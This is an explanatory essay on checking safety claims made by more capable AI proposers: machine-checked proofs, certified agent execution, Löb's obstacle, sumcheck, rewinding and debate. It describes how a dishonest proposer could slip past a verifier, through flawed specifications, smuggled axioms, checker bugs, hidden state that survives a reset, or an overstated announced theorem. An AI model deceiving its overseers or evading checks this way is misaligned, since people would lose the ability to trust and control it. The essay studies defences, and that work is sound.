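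None of these filters contained a loop. A proof about a loop needs a statement that stays true on every pass, and such a statement is often hard to find. In 1998 Necula and Lee described a compiler for a subset of C that produced the proofs automatically. The policy for the filters covered little more than memory access and termination, so a filter that threw away every packet would have passed.

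The accelerator has claims that suit this method. Suppose the control circuit opens a valve only if an operator has requested it (*r*) and the magnet is not at full field (*m*). The dangerous combination, an open valve at full field, is then

$$(r \wedge \neg m) \wedge m = \text{false}.$$

That one line covers all 2⁴⁰ cases because it doesn't depend on the other conditions. A proof is this short only when the design is safe for a general reason. If each case is safe for its own reason, the shortest proof may be about as long as the list of cases, and a verifier with 2²⁰ steps couldn't read it.

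### How far machine-checked proofs reach now

For decades, the method was rare because finding proofs took so much work. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The article describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The researchers started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many strange inputs to see whether it crashes, and turned each test into a claim about every input.

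EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes how Claude proved that no input under 64 megabytes causes a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion in any of 239 test programs. There are roughly 2 to the power of half a billion such inputs, so testing could never have covered them all. The work took a few weeks, and the small core program of the proof system Rocq checked the result.

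OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs came to about 180 million lines, with some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. The proofs assume a particular model of the processor and of Linux, and they do not cover other ways of using the libraries.

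Mathematics shows more clearly that a checker can accept a proof its users could not have found. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since 1979. It concerns the permanent, a quantity computed from a square grid of numbers. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that no polynomial-sized circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, although such circuits can compute the similar-looking determinant. Both proofs establish a lower bound on the circuit's size, and Anthropic's bound is stronger.

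Anthropic's version of its VP ≠ VNP proof for the proof system Lean fills 324 files and about 73,000 lines, according to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI's runs to 440,000 lines, according to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (新智元, 2026). Tom Gur, a Cambridge researcher whose comments appear in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), judged the advance far beyond the techniques mathematicians previously had, but Lean's core did not need any of those techniques to check it.

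A machine-checkable proof can save a lot of time. Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a proof that a computer could check in full, producing 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

People still have to read the statements that a machine-checked proof depends on. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Google team used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that state the desired properties and describe how the processor behaves. Lean checks the proof lines, so nobody has to read them. But a mistake in the 26,000 lines could make the whole proof irrelevant to the real software.

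### Checking each action before it happens

With proof-carrying code, the verifier checks safety before a program starts. When a plan unfolds over time, the verifier can instead check each action just before it takes effect. In *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (2026), Zhou, Jiang and colleagues tried this on tasks such as charging a household battery and scheduling power stations. An untrusted AI drafts several actions in a row. A trusted program checks them in order and stops at the first one that would break a constraint, such as a limit on the battery's charge. A separate test cuts the draft short if it is safe but too expensive. The system carries out the longest stretch that passes both tests. If nothing passes, a slower trusted solver chooses the next action.

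One 12-billion-parameter language model broke the battery's constraints in 98 percent of runs when it acted directly. With the checks, the system carried out no forbidden action. The researchers also built an attacker that knew how the checker worked and replanned at every step to cause a violation. Without the checks, it broke a constraint in every run. The checks prevented all of these violations, but the system fell back on the slow solver every time and so gained no speed. When a more useful model scheduled power stations, the system ran almost three times as fast as the solver alone, at 2.1 percent higher cost.

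The safety check has to be exact. If a learned program's danger scores can be off by as much as 0.1, an action that is over the limit by 0.05 might get through. Zhou and colleagues therefore use learned estimates only to judge cost, where an error wastes money but cannot cause a violation.

Their guarantee requires that the checker can compute what each action does and that a safe alternative is always available. Both conditions are easy to meet for a battery controller. The accelerator's approver can't rely on either, because nobody can compute the effect of the first full-power run in this way, and there may be no safe next action once the harm has begun.

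### What a valid proof leaves open

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that one should speak only of verifying particular properties of a program, though people often call software "formally verified" as if that meant it had no bugs. The proof needs no human review, but the definitions, the model of the machine and the program that checks the proof do, and a mistake in any of them can invalidate the result.

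The **specification** may be wrong. Someone who asks for a program that returns a list in order, but forgets to require that the list contain the original items, must accept a program that always returns an empty list. A dishonest proposer would look for such mistakes, which are common even in small tasks. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) examined a benchmark of 161 short programming problems with formal specifications and found arguable errors in 80 of the specifications, all of which the benchmark's creators had accepted.

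A checked theorem can also differ from the one announced. In October 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old conjecture about how long certain search problems must take to solve. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that the theorem OpenAI checked in Lean was weaker than the one it announced. Anthropic used AI models, rather than a mechanical test, to compare its Lean proof with the printed one. Lean confirms that the steps lead to the formal statement, but somebody has to read that statement and decide whether it means what they wanted.

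The available specification language may also be unable to express the requirement. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, points out that TLA+, a popular one, cannot express every property people want. The effort needed to produce a proof is also falling faster than the effort needed to write a specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, writing for a company that sells verification, think the bottleneck has moved to choosing what to prove and how to model it.

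A proof may also rest on **axioms** that the verifier would reject. In Lean, an axiom is a statement that the checker accepts without proof, so a proposer could add one that amounts to "this design is safe" and derive the rest correctly. The Ethereum Foundation audited proofs about SP1, a system for showing cryptographically that a program ran correctly, by listing every assumption behind them. The list included the usual trust in Lean and in a description of the processor, as well as assumptions that memory behaves consistently and that certain lookup tables are correct. A tool called comparator automates part of this work by checking that a submitted proof establishes the statement in a trusted file and uses only permitted axioms. Keles describes it as becoming the standard way to validate new Lean proofs.

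The **checker** could be faulty too. Even a rare bug matters when a powerful AI is searching for it, since the AI needs to get only one false proof through. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, rightly argues that certainty is impossible because every checker needs another to check it, and an error in a checker that verified itself might make it wrongly report that it is correct. But the people verifying the plan can make the remaining doubt small by keeping the checker short enough for many people to read, as Necula and Lee did, and by running each proof through several checkers that different teams wrote. A false proof would then have to exploit a bug in every checker.

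With enough care, people can prove subtle properties of real systems. Proofcraft (2026), an Australian company, completed a proof in August 2026 that seL4 on a common type of processor stops applications from learning information without authorisation. No checker can confirm confidentiality for every program, but this proof covers only one, which engineers designed to be provable. This proof too comes with a published list of assumptions.

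### A correct proof about the wrong machine

An accelerator can fail even if the specification, the axioms and the checker are all in order. Suppose the danger is that a tank of liquid helium bursts, which it may do if it absorbs more than 100 megajoules of heat. The proposer's model says that each of the 40 conditions adds at most 2 megajoules when it is switched on. Write *xᵢ* = 1 if condition *i* is on and 0 if it is off, and *hᵢ* for the heat it adds. Then

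$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{40} h_i x_i \le 40 \times 2 = 80 < 100.$$

The checker confirms this with about forty additions, and the proof covers all 2⁴⁰ cases. Every step of the proof is correct, but the model leaves out quenching, in which one of the superconducting magnets suddenly regains its electrical resistance and turns its stored energy into heat. Suppose a quench adds 30 megajoules. If every condition that is on adds its full 2 megajoules, a quench may burst the tank when 36 or more conditions are on, because 36 × 2 + 30 = 102. That many conditions are on in 102,091 of the 2⁴⁰ cases.

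Something similar happened in September 2008 at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. A faulty electrical connection between two magnets failed, and an arc punctured the helium enclosure. The engineers had planned for helium leaks, but this one was much faster than the relief valves could handle, and the pressure pushed heavy magnets out of position.

The proof is still useful because it shows that the modelled processes leave at least 20 megajoules to spare. The verifier can then ask whether anything outside the model could add more than that. Physicists can answer this for a quench by calculating the energy stored in a magnet, without checking any of the trillion cases. But they can only do this for processes they think of, and a proposer that knows of another may not mention it.

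### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to base the control of powerful AI on proofs about the physical world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a system with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how an AI's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier*, in the paper's narrower sense of a program, produces a certificate that the AI's behaviour meets the specification according to the world model.

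The world model may include uncertainty. Instead of one model, people can write down a set of models 𝓜 that they consider plausible, and demand that the chance of harm stay below a limit *ε* in all of them:

$$\sup_{M \in \mathcal{M}} P_M(\text{harm} \mid \text{plan}) \le \varepsilon.$$

If one of these models had included quenching, and a quench had been likely enough, the proposer could not have proved the accelerator safe. The guarantee holds as long as some model in the set describes the relevant part of reality well enough.

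Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that we should not expect strong guarantees of this kind. Proofs are about symbols, and they apply to the world only as far as the models behind them are accurate. Those models are incomplete in every field complicated enough to matter. For example, nobody has a model of the human body good enough to prove that a new molecule is harmless. Even a perfect model would need measurements of the starting conditions that nobody can make. A more capable AI could write a better model, but people would then have to judge the model, which might be as hard as judging the plan.

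Supporters reply that a safety proof does not need a complete model. Engineers routinely use pessimistic bounds, such as the most heat a component could produce, and these can hold even when the model's details are wrong. People can also make the proof easier by putting the AI in charge of a well-understood system, such as a power grid, or by building hardware whose behaviour is easy to predict. A monitor can then compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simple backup controller when they diverge.

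These are good answers for a power grid, but they help much less with a machine built to explore unfamiliar physics. A monitor is useful only if the harm develops slowly enough for the backup to stop it, and pessimistic bounds cover only the processes that people know to bound. Dickson's objection is much weaker against a narrow claim, such as a limit on the heat a tank absorbs, which may need only a short list of physical assumptions.

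The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple designed. The original plan was to develop languages for writing world models and specifications, train AI to work with them, and test the result in areas such as energy and healthcare. ARIA changed the plan towards the end of 2025, dropping an £18 million grant for a new organisation to develop the AI, apparently because general-purpose models were improving quickly without it. It went into 2026 concentrating on the mathematical tools, which fits Tolmach and Klaus's view of where the bottleneck now is.

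### Why a verifier can't approve proofs in advance

So far the verifier has checked a separate proof for each plan. It could save time by approving any plan that the proposer has proved safe, without checking the proof. However, a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows why a verifier cannot justify this policy by its own rules of proof.

Let *T* be those rules, and assume they are strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Write □A for "a proof of A exists in *T*". The policy relies on the principle that whatever *T* proves is true, which means □A → A for every statement A. This looks harmless, since anyone who uses *T* presumably believes its theorems. But Löb's theorem says that

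$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } \Box A \rightarrow A, \text{ then } T \text{ proves } A.$$

The argument uses a sentence that refers to itself, much as Gödel's does:

1. Construct a sentence S that is equivalent in *T* to "if *T* proves S, then A", or □S → A.
2. Suppose *T* proves S. Then *T* also proves □S → A. *T* can also confirm that it has proved S, so it proves □S. Putting these together, *T* proves A. All of this reasoning can take place inside *T*, which gives □S → □A.
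3. Now assume that *T* proves □A → A. Combining this with step 2 gives □S → A.
4. But □S → A is just what S says, so *T* has proved S, and therefore □S. With step 3, this gives A.

If *T* could prove the principle for every A, it could prove the principle for "1 = 2", and would then prove that 1 = 2. So rules that are free of contradiction cannot be used to prove that they are reliable in general.

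Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in 2013 that Löb's theorem creates a problem, which they called the Löbian obstacle, for an AI that builds a successor. Suppose the successor uses the same rules *T* as its builder and takes an action only after proving it safe. To approve the successor in advance, the builder needs to prove that all the successor's actions will be safe. It knows that a proof will exist for each action, but to conclude that the action is safe, it must also prove □A → A, meaning that if a proof of safety exists, the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, the builder can prove this only for actions that it could already prove safe itself. It would therefore have to do the successor's thinking in advance, which building a successor was meant to avoid.

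A builder can more easily trust a reasoner weaker than itself. For example, one whose rules are *T* plus the axiom that *T* is reliable can approve a successor that uses only *T*. But that successor can only approve a still weaker one, so the rules get weaker with each generation. A dangerous plan usually comes from a proposer at least as strong as the verifier, so this approach does not help much.

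The obstacle disappears if the proposer supplies a proof of A in *T*. The verifier can then check the proof line by line and reach A by its own rules, without assuming anything about proofs it has not seen. It still trusts *T*, just as mathematicians trust their axioms without being able to prove them consistent. A proposer with stronger rules can also supply proofs if it states its extra axioms, so that the verifier can decide whether to accept them. For example, one extra axiom, that the verifier's rules are consistent, is enough to prove the safety of the previous section's plan, which opens a vault only if those rules contradict each other.

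Checking every proof is practical for someone who approves one accelerator a year. It is harder for someone overseeing an AI that makes thousands of decisions an hour, unless each check takes as little computation as those in Zhou and colleagues' battery system. Even a single proof can be too long to check. The accelerator's verifier can take about a million steps, which is too few to read a tenth of the lines in Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

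## Questioning a single proposer with interactive proofs

A verifier that cannot read a long proof can question the proposer instead. In an *interactive proof*, the verifier sends random questions, the proposer answers them, and the verifier accepts or rejects the claim. The verifier's random choices make the protocol sound. Even if the proposer has unlimited computing power and answers however it likes, only a small, stated fraction of those choices will lead the verifier to accept a false claim.

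The verifier needs to choose its questions at random. If it followed a fixed rule, the proposer could work out the whole conversation in advance and submit it as an ordinary written proof.

An interactive proof is far more likely than random spot checks to expose a single disastrous case among the accelerator's 2⁴⁰ cases. This is because the verifier asks about a polynomial built from all the cases, and one bad case changes the polynomial's value at almost every point.

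### Forty rounds instead of a trillion cases

To build the polynomial, write each of the 40 conditions as a variable that is 0 or 1, and write the test for failure as a formula *g* that equals 1 for a disastrous case and 0 for a safe one. "*a* and *b*" becomes *ab*, "not *a*" becomes 1 − *a*, and "*a* or *b*" becomes *a* + *b* − *ab*. The number of disastrous cases is then

$$H = \sum_{x_1 \in \{0,1\}} \cdots \sum_{x_{40} \in \{0,1\}} g(x_1, \ldots, x_{40}),$$

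and the proposer claims that *H* = 0.

The arithmetic takes place in a finite field *F*, here the whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 for the prime *p* = 2⁶¹ − 1, with results wrapping round to 0 at *p*. *H* is at most 2⁴⁰, so wrapping cannot make a nonzero count of failures look like zero. The verifier can also put values other than 0 and 1 into the formula, such as a valve setting of 37, even though they have no physical meaning. Suppose no variable appears in *g* with a power above 3.

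Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised a way to check such a sum, the *sumcheck protocol*:

1. The proposer sends a polynomial *s*₁(*X*) of degree at most 3. It is supposed to be the sum of *g* over all settings of *x*₂ to *x*₄₀, with *X* in place of *x*₁. The verifier checks that *s*₁(0) + *s*₁(1) equals the claimed total, 0.
2. The verifier picks a random number *r*₁ from the field and sends it. The proposer must now defend the value *s*₁(*r*₁). It fixes *x*₁ at *r*₁ and sends a polynomial *s*₂(*X*) for the next variable, and the verifier checks that *s*₂(0) + *s*₂(1) = *s*₁(*r*₁).
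3. They continue in this way, one variable per round, for 40 rounds.
4. The verifier picks *r*₄₀, works out *g*(*r*₁, …, *r*₄₀) for itself, and accepts if the result equals *s*₄₀(*r*₄₀).

An example with two conditions shows how the verifier catches a lie. Let *x*₁ = 1 mean that the valve is open and *x*₂ = 1 that the magnet is at full strength. Disaster requires both, so *g* = *x*₁*x*₂ and the true total over the four cases is 1, but the proposer claims 0. Let the field be the numbers from 0 to 100, with arithmetic modulo 101. The correct first polynomial is *X*, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, so sending it would expose the lie. The proposer instead sends the constant 0, which passes because its values add up to 0. The verifier picks *r*₁ = 37, where the true value is 37 but the proposer's is 0. To defend that 0, the proposer sends the constant 0 again. The verifier picks *r*₂ = 58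 and computes 37 × 58 = 2,146, which is 25 modulo 101. This doesn't match the proposer's 0, so the verifier rejects the claim. The lie escapes detection only if at least one of the two random numbers is 0, which has a probability of about 2 percent.

The same thing happens with 40 variables. A proposer with a false total has to send a wrong polynomial in the first round, because the right one would fail the check. Two different polynomials of degree at most 3 agree at no more than 3 points. Unless *r*₁ is one of those points, the proposer starts the next round with another false value to defend, and the verifier's own calculation exposes the last of them. Katz, in *ZK Proofs*, a set of lecture slides, gives the general bound on the error as the sum of the variables' degrees divided by the size of the field. For the accelerator,

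$$P(\text{a false total passes}) \le \frac{40\,d}{|F|} = \frac{40 \times 3}{2^{61}-1} \approx 5 \times 10^{-17},$$

or about one in 19 quadrillion.

The verifier does a few hundred arithmetic operations and evaluates *g* once. The messages total about 200 numbers, or 1.6 kilobytes. An honest proposer must evaluate *g* about four trillion times, roughly four times the work of the original sweep.

The verifier must keep each random number secret until the proposer has sent its polynomial. If the liar in the small example had known that *r*₁ would be 37, it could have sent 41 + 19*X*. The values of this polynomial at 0 and 1 are 41 and 60, which add up to 101 and so count as 0, and its value at 37 is 37, which matches the true polynomial. The liar could then have answered honestly for the rest of the conversation, and the verifier would have accepted a false total.

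Sumcheck works even when each of the trillion cases is safe for a different reason, which might make a written proof too long to read. It can also prove a nonzero count. A proposer that knows exactly ten cases are disastrous can prove *H* = 10, which lets the verifier distinguish that design from one with ten thousand disastrous cases, as a million random checks could not.

However, the verifier still has to evaluate *g* at the end, so the formula must be short enough to compute within the verifier's million steps. The arithmetic must also be exact, whereas physical simulations usually round. In *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues extend the method to claims that a sum is approximately *H*. The verifier allows a small error in each round, and the larger a false total's error is relative to that tolerance, the less likely it is to pass. A proposer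 probably could not hide a large misstatement, but it might get a small one accepted.

### Delegating a whole computation

Interactive proofs also exist for computations that are not a sum of one short formula. The theorem IP = PSPACE, which Adi Shamir published in 1992, shows that they exist for every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, even if the solution takes an astronomical amount of time. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in a game with a limited number of moves. But an honest proposer may need that astronomical time to answer the questions, so the theorem is little use to someone deciding whether to approve a real machine.

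*Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) describes a protocol for proposers with realistic computing power. It treats a computation as layers of simple gates. The proposer states the output, and the two parties use sumcheck to turn a claim about one layer into a claim about the layer beneath it, until they reach a claim about the input, which the verifier can check directly. The verifier's work grows with the length of the input and the number of layers, but hardly at all with the number of gates.

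The accelerator's sweep suits this protocol because a computer could test all 2⁴⁰ cases in parallel and add up the results in about 40 more layers. The protocol would save no work on a simulation of a trillion time steps in which each step depends on the one before, because that computation has at least a trillion layers. The circuit's layout must also be regular enough to describe briefly.

A verifier can avoid the dependence on layers if it accepts a weaker guarantee. In a *succinct argument*, the proposer first commits to a full record of the computation by sending a short cryptographic fingerprint of it, then reveals only the few entries the verifier asks for. Joe Kilian showed in 1992 how to do this for any claim that has an efficiently checkable proof. Later versions need no interaction, and blockchains use them widely. But succinct arguments are sound only against a proposer that cannot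 break the cryptography, for example by finding two records with the same fingerprint.

That is an uncomfortable assumption to make about a more capable party. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) point out that AI is already giving people reason to doubt such assumptions. They cite AI-written refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which were still under review at the time, and an algorithm that would speed up attacks on the elliptic-curve problem behind many digital signatures if those results hold. The algorithm would not break the fingerprints, which rely on a different problem, but a verifier has less reason than it had a year ago to assume that an unsolved problem will always be hard.

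### When the calculation consults an oracle

All these protocols assume that the computation is fully written down. The assessment of a real plan usually is not, because it depends on sources such as an engineer's opinion of a weld, a database or a laboratory measurement. Theorists call such a source an *oracle*, meaning that the parties can query it but cannot inspect how it works. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of an AI that drafts a long legal contract. Whether each passage is correct depends on human judgement, and the aim is to avoid paying an expert to read the whole contract.

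In the last step of sumcheck, the verifier evaluates the formula at a meaningless point such as (37, 58), but an engineer couldn't say whether the machine is safe with the valve at 37 and the magnet at 58. A proof system *relativises* if its guarantees hold whatever the oracle is. The classical results, including IP = PSPACE, do not relativise. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute believe that an interactive proof must relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

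No protocol can completely remove this obstacle. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved that a verifier cannot check some computations if it makes far fewer oracle queries than they do. This holds even if the verifier can question the proposer and the proposer has limited computing power.

For example, suppose a plan is safe only if the answers to all *t* questions are "yes", but one answer, at a random position, is "no". The proposer behaves exactly as an honest proposer would if every answer were "yes", so the verifier can detect the difference only by asking the oracle that one question. If it asks *q* questions, its chance of finding the right one is at most *q*/*t*, which is about one in a million for 2²⁰ questions out of 2⁴⁰.

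Barbara and colleagues needed a harder proof than this because they showed that the failure occurs even when the oracle's answers are random and the proposer can ask only a limited number of questions. But their cheating proposer also runs the honest strategy with one answer reversed.

### Spot checks on a robust computation

A verifier can avoid the impossibility result if it knows more about the computation or the oracle. Chen and colleagues consider a *robust computation*, whose result stays the same even if a small fraction *ε* of the oracle's answers are wrong. They argue this is a natural requirement when the oracle is human judgement. People make mistakes, so a verdict that a few mistakes could reverse would not mean much.

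Robustness makes spot checks effective. If the true verdict is "unsafe", a proposer can reach "safe" only by falsifying more than a fraction *ε* of the answers, so random checks have a good chance of finding a false one. The most economical protocol for robust computations works as follows:

1. The proposer runs the whole computation and lists every question it put to the oracle, with the answer.
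2. It sends a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which stops it from changing any entry later.
3. It gives a succinct argument that a list with this fingerprint leads to the claimed verdict.
4. The verifier picks 2/*ε* random entries, the proposer reveals them, and the verifier puts those questions to the oracle itself.

If more than a fraction *ε* of the entries are false, the probability that every check misses them is at most (1 − *ε*)^(2/*ε*), which is below 14 percent. The verifier can make this probability as small as it likes by repeating the protocol.

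Chen and colleagues compare four protocols. In the table, *ℓ* is the number of questions posed during the computation, *n* is the length of its input, *D* is its number of layers, and *d* is the number of stages in which later questions depend on earlier answers. The figures in the table omit constant and logarithmic factors, as well as factors that depend on the desired level of certainty.

| What the verifier must know | Sound against | Verifier's time | Questions to the oracle | Rounds |
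|---|---|---|---|---|
| The computation is robust and its questions do not depend on earlier answers | Any proposer | *εℓD* + 1/*ε* + *n* | 1/*ε* | *D* |
| The computation is robust | Any proposer | *d*(*εℓD* + 1/*ε* + *n*) | *d*/*ε* | *dD* |
| The computation is robust | Proposers that cannot break the cryptography | 1/*ε* + *n* | 1/*ε* | Constant |
| The oracle is a low-degree polynomial | Proposers that cannot break the cryptography | *n* | 1 | About log *n* |

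If the computation involves 2⁴⁰ questions, the protocols that avoid cryptography take more steps than the accelerator's verifier can perform. The verifier can use a smaller *ε* than the computation allows, but *εℓD* + 1/*ε* is at least 2√(*ℓD*) for every *ε*. Even with a single layer, that is 2²¹ steps, twice the verifier's budget, before counting the factors the table leaves out.

The low-degree protocol needs only one question to the oracle and no robustness. The proposer commits to one polynomial encoding all its questions and another encoding all the answers, and the verifier compares them at a random point. Anyone with a complete database can extend it to such a polynomial, so this method could catch a plan whose danger depends on a single entry in a table of measurements. It does not work when the oracle is an engineer, for the same reason that sumcheck does not. Chen and colleagues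 see the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could imitate.

### Rewinding the proposer

When the proposer is an AI, a verifier that controls the computer it runs on can save the AI's state, ask a question, then restore the saved state and ask a different question. The AI will have no memory of the first question. Guan and colleagues use this technique in place of cryptography.

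A liar questioned in the ordinary way can shape each answer to fit the ones it has already given. If the verifier restores the AI to the same saved state before every question, the AI cannot take its other answers into account. Its state at that moment already determines what it would answer to any question, just as if it had written all its answers down. The protocol has these steps:

1. The AI runs the computation and records every oracle answer and every intermediate result. It encodes the record with an error-correcting code, in which any two different records have encodings that differ in many places. It does not send the encoding.
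2. The verifier saves the AI's state. By asking for a few symbols of the encoding, and restoring the state before each request, it checks that the record fits the circuit and leads to the claimed verdict.
3. It picks (ln 6)/*ε* of the oracle questions at random, rounded up, recovers each question and its recorded answer, and puts the question to the oracle itself.
4. It accepts if every check succeeds.

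Guan and colleagues prove that an honest AI always passes and that a dishonest one passes with a false verdict at most one time in three, however much computing power it has. Running the protocol 26 times, and restoring the AI between runs, cuts this to less than one in a trillion. Apart from logarithmic factors, the verifier's time grows only with the length of the input and output and with 1/*ε*. The AI's work is proportional to the size of the computation.

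The verifier first has to read the circuit, which takes time roughly proportional to its size. This is worthwhile if the verifier will check the same circuit on many inputs, such as thousands of contracts. For a single accelerator with a trillion-gate assessment, just reading the circuit would exceed the budget. The verifier can skip this step if the circuit consists of identical blocks, as it would for a sweep that applies the same test to every case.

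Guan and colleagues ran the protocol on 50 images of handwritten digits. The oracle was a classifier that sees only six pixels of an image and names the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. Each computation ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels and reported whether a majority of the answers matched a proposed digit. The computations used between 2⁸ and 2²⁶ queries, and the protocol had an error of about one in a trillion.

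| Questions in the computation | Questions the verifier asked (median) | Verifier's time compared with doing the computation | AI's time compared with doing the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 times | 4,809 times |
| 65,536 | 76 | 46 times | 117 times |
| 4,194,304 | 76 | 1.17 times | 61 times |
| 67,108,864 | 80 | 0.12 times | 59 times |

The verifier put about 76 questions to the classifier, whether the full computation required 256 or several million. Checking became faster than running the computation once it required about seven million. That figure is pessimistic, because the researchers had worked out the classifier's answers in advance and each one took a fraction of a nanosecond to look up. With a slower oracle, such as a large AI model or a person, checking would be faster even for much smaller computations.

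The experiment measures how much work the protocol takes, but it does not show that the protocol was needed. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier could estimate a majority without a proposer by sampling about as many answers itself. They also chose images whose results were already robust. A proposer becomes useful when the computation processes the answers further or when later questions depend on earlier answers, but they have not yet tested either case.

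The guarantee fails if the AI can store anything outside the state that the verifier restores. An AI that could write to a file, send a message to another copy of itself, or post to a website could learn which questions the verifier had already asked. The verifier must run the AI on a machine the verifier controls and block every way for information to survive a reset. The verifier cannot use this method on a company that submits a plan, or on an AI that runs on the company's servers.

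### A danger that depends on one judgement

Rewinding does not change the number of questions the verifier has to ask, which is still on the order of 1/*ε*. This is cheap in the digit experiment because the verdict could survive nearly a third of the answers being wrong. The cost rises quickly for more delicate verdicts:

| Share of wrong answers the verdict can survive (*ε*) | Questions for an error of one in three | Questions for an error of about one in a trillion |
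|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 6 | 80 |
| 1 percent | 180 | 2,828 |
| 0.1 percent | 1,792 | 28,405 |
| One in a million | 1,791,760 | About 28 million |

Suppose the accelerator's assessment involves a million judgements by engineers, and a single wrong one would make a disastrous design look safe. The formula calls for at least 1.8 million questions, which is more than the number of judgements, so the verifier has to ask about every one and the proposer saves it no work. At five minutes per question, that would take one engineer about 40 years.

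Dangerous plans are likely to have this form. The accident at the Large Hadron Collider began with one faulty electrical connection among thousands. A safety review that requires every component to pass is about as far from robust as a computation can be, because a single failure changes the result.

Chen and colleagues suggest making computations robust through redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority. This protects the verdict against occasional human error, but it barely helps with the cost of checking. If the verifier has *N* questions and asks each one *k* times, a liar must falsify about *k*/2 answers out of *kN* to reverse the majority on one question. That is a fraction of

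$$\frac{k/2}{kN} = \frac{1}{2N},$$

which does not depend on *k*. The verifier still needs a few times *N* checks. To do better, it would have to design the assessment so that one dangerous fact affects a large share of all the judgements. Polynomials do this for a formula, which is why sumcheck can catch one bad case in a trillion, but nobody knows a general way to do it for human opinion.

The verifier also needs to know *ε* to decide how many questions to ask. In the digit experiment, Guan and colleagues calculated it exactly by counting all the votes, which is infeasible for a real plan. If the proposer designed the assessment, it might have chosen one more fragile than it appears. The proofs also establish only which verdict follows from the oracle's answers, so if every engineer makes the same mistake about quenching, the spot checks will all succeed and the verdict will still be wrong.

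### Signed answers and secret evidence

A proposer may have honest reasons to keep its evidence secret, such as protecting a trade secret in the composition of a new alloy. Cryptographers call a proof *zero-knowledge* if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the claim is true. Such proofs exist for a very wide range of ordinary computations. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) shows that some computations that consult an oracle have no such proof, even if the verifier can run for as long as the computation itself.

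In one of their examples, a company claims to have a drug molecule that passes every test in a set. To check this, the verifier must ask the laboratory about the molecule, but it can't do so without knowing the molecule's structure, which the company keeps secret. In their proof, each candidate molecule has its own row of random test results. A verifier that never asks about the right row can't distinguish an honest company from one that picked a molecule at random and pretended it had passed.

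The laboratory can solve this problem by digitally signing each question together with its answer. Anyone can then confirm that the laboratory gave that answer without asking it again. The company can prove that it holds correctly signed results supporting its claim without revealing the results or the molecule. Chiesa and colleagues show that, if secure cryptographic fingerprints exist, this works for every computation with an oracle, and the verifier's check is short.

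Signatures can also avoid the one-in-a-million problem, even when the proposer has nothing to hide. A proposer cannot falsify even one signed answer, so the verifier needs neither spot checks nor a robust computation. But the verifier has to trust whoever holds the signing key to sign only genuine answers and to keep the key safe from a very capable proposer. The signer must also have answered every question that comes up in the computation. That is feasible for a laboratory instrument or a database, but it would take the accelerator's engineers the same 40 years.

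## Setting two capable systems to argue before a weaker judge

A verifier can find one false judgement among a million with far less work if a second capable system is rewarded for exposing it. In a *debate*, the proposer defends its claim, a rival system called the critic attacks it, and the verifier judges. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems this way, in a zero-sum game where each is rewarded for convincing the judge. The paper compared debate to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a champion's move is good, but can have another champion play out the game against the first and count the score at the end.

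### Forty rounds of halving

Suppose the proposer has run the accelerator's sweep while keeping a running count of disastrous cases, and claims that the count after all 2⁴⁰ cases is 0. The critic has run the same sweep and counted 1, because case number 700 billion is disastrous. The judge can settle the dispute without repeating the sweep:

1. The judge asks the proposer for the count halfway through, after about 550 billion cases. The proposer answers 0.
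2. The critic must say which half contains the mistake. It also counted 0 at the halfway point, so it disputes the second half.
3. The judge asks for the count in the middle of that half, after about 825 billion cases. The proposer again answers 0. The critic's count is 1 by then, so it disputes the stretch between 550 and 825 billion.
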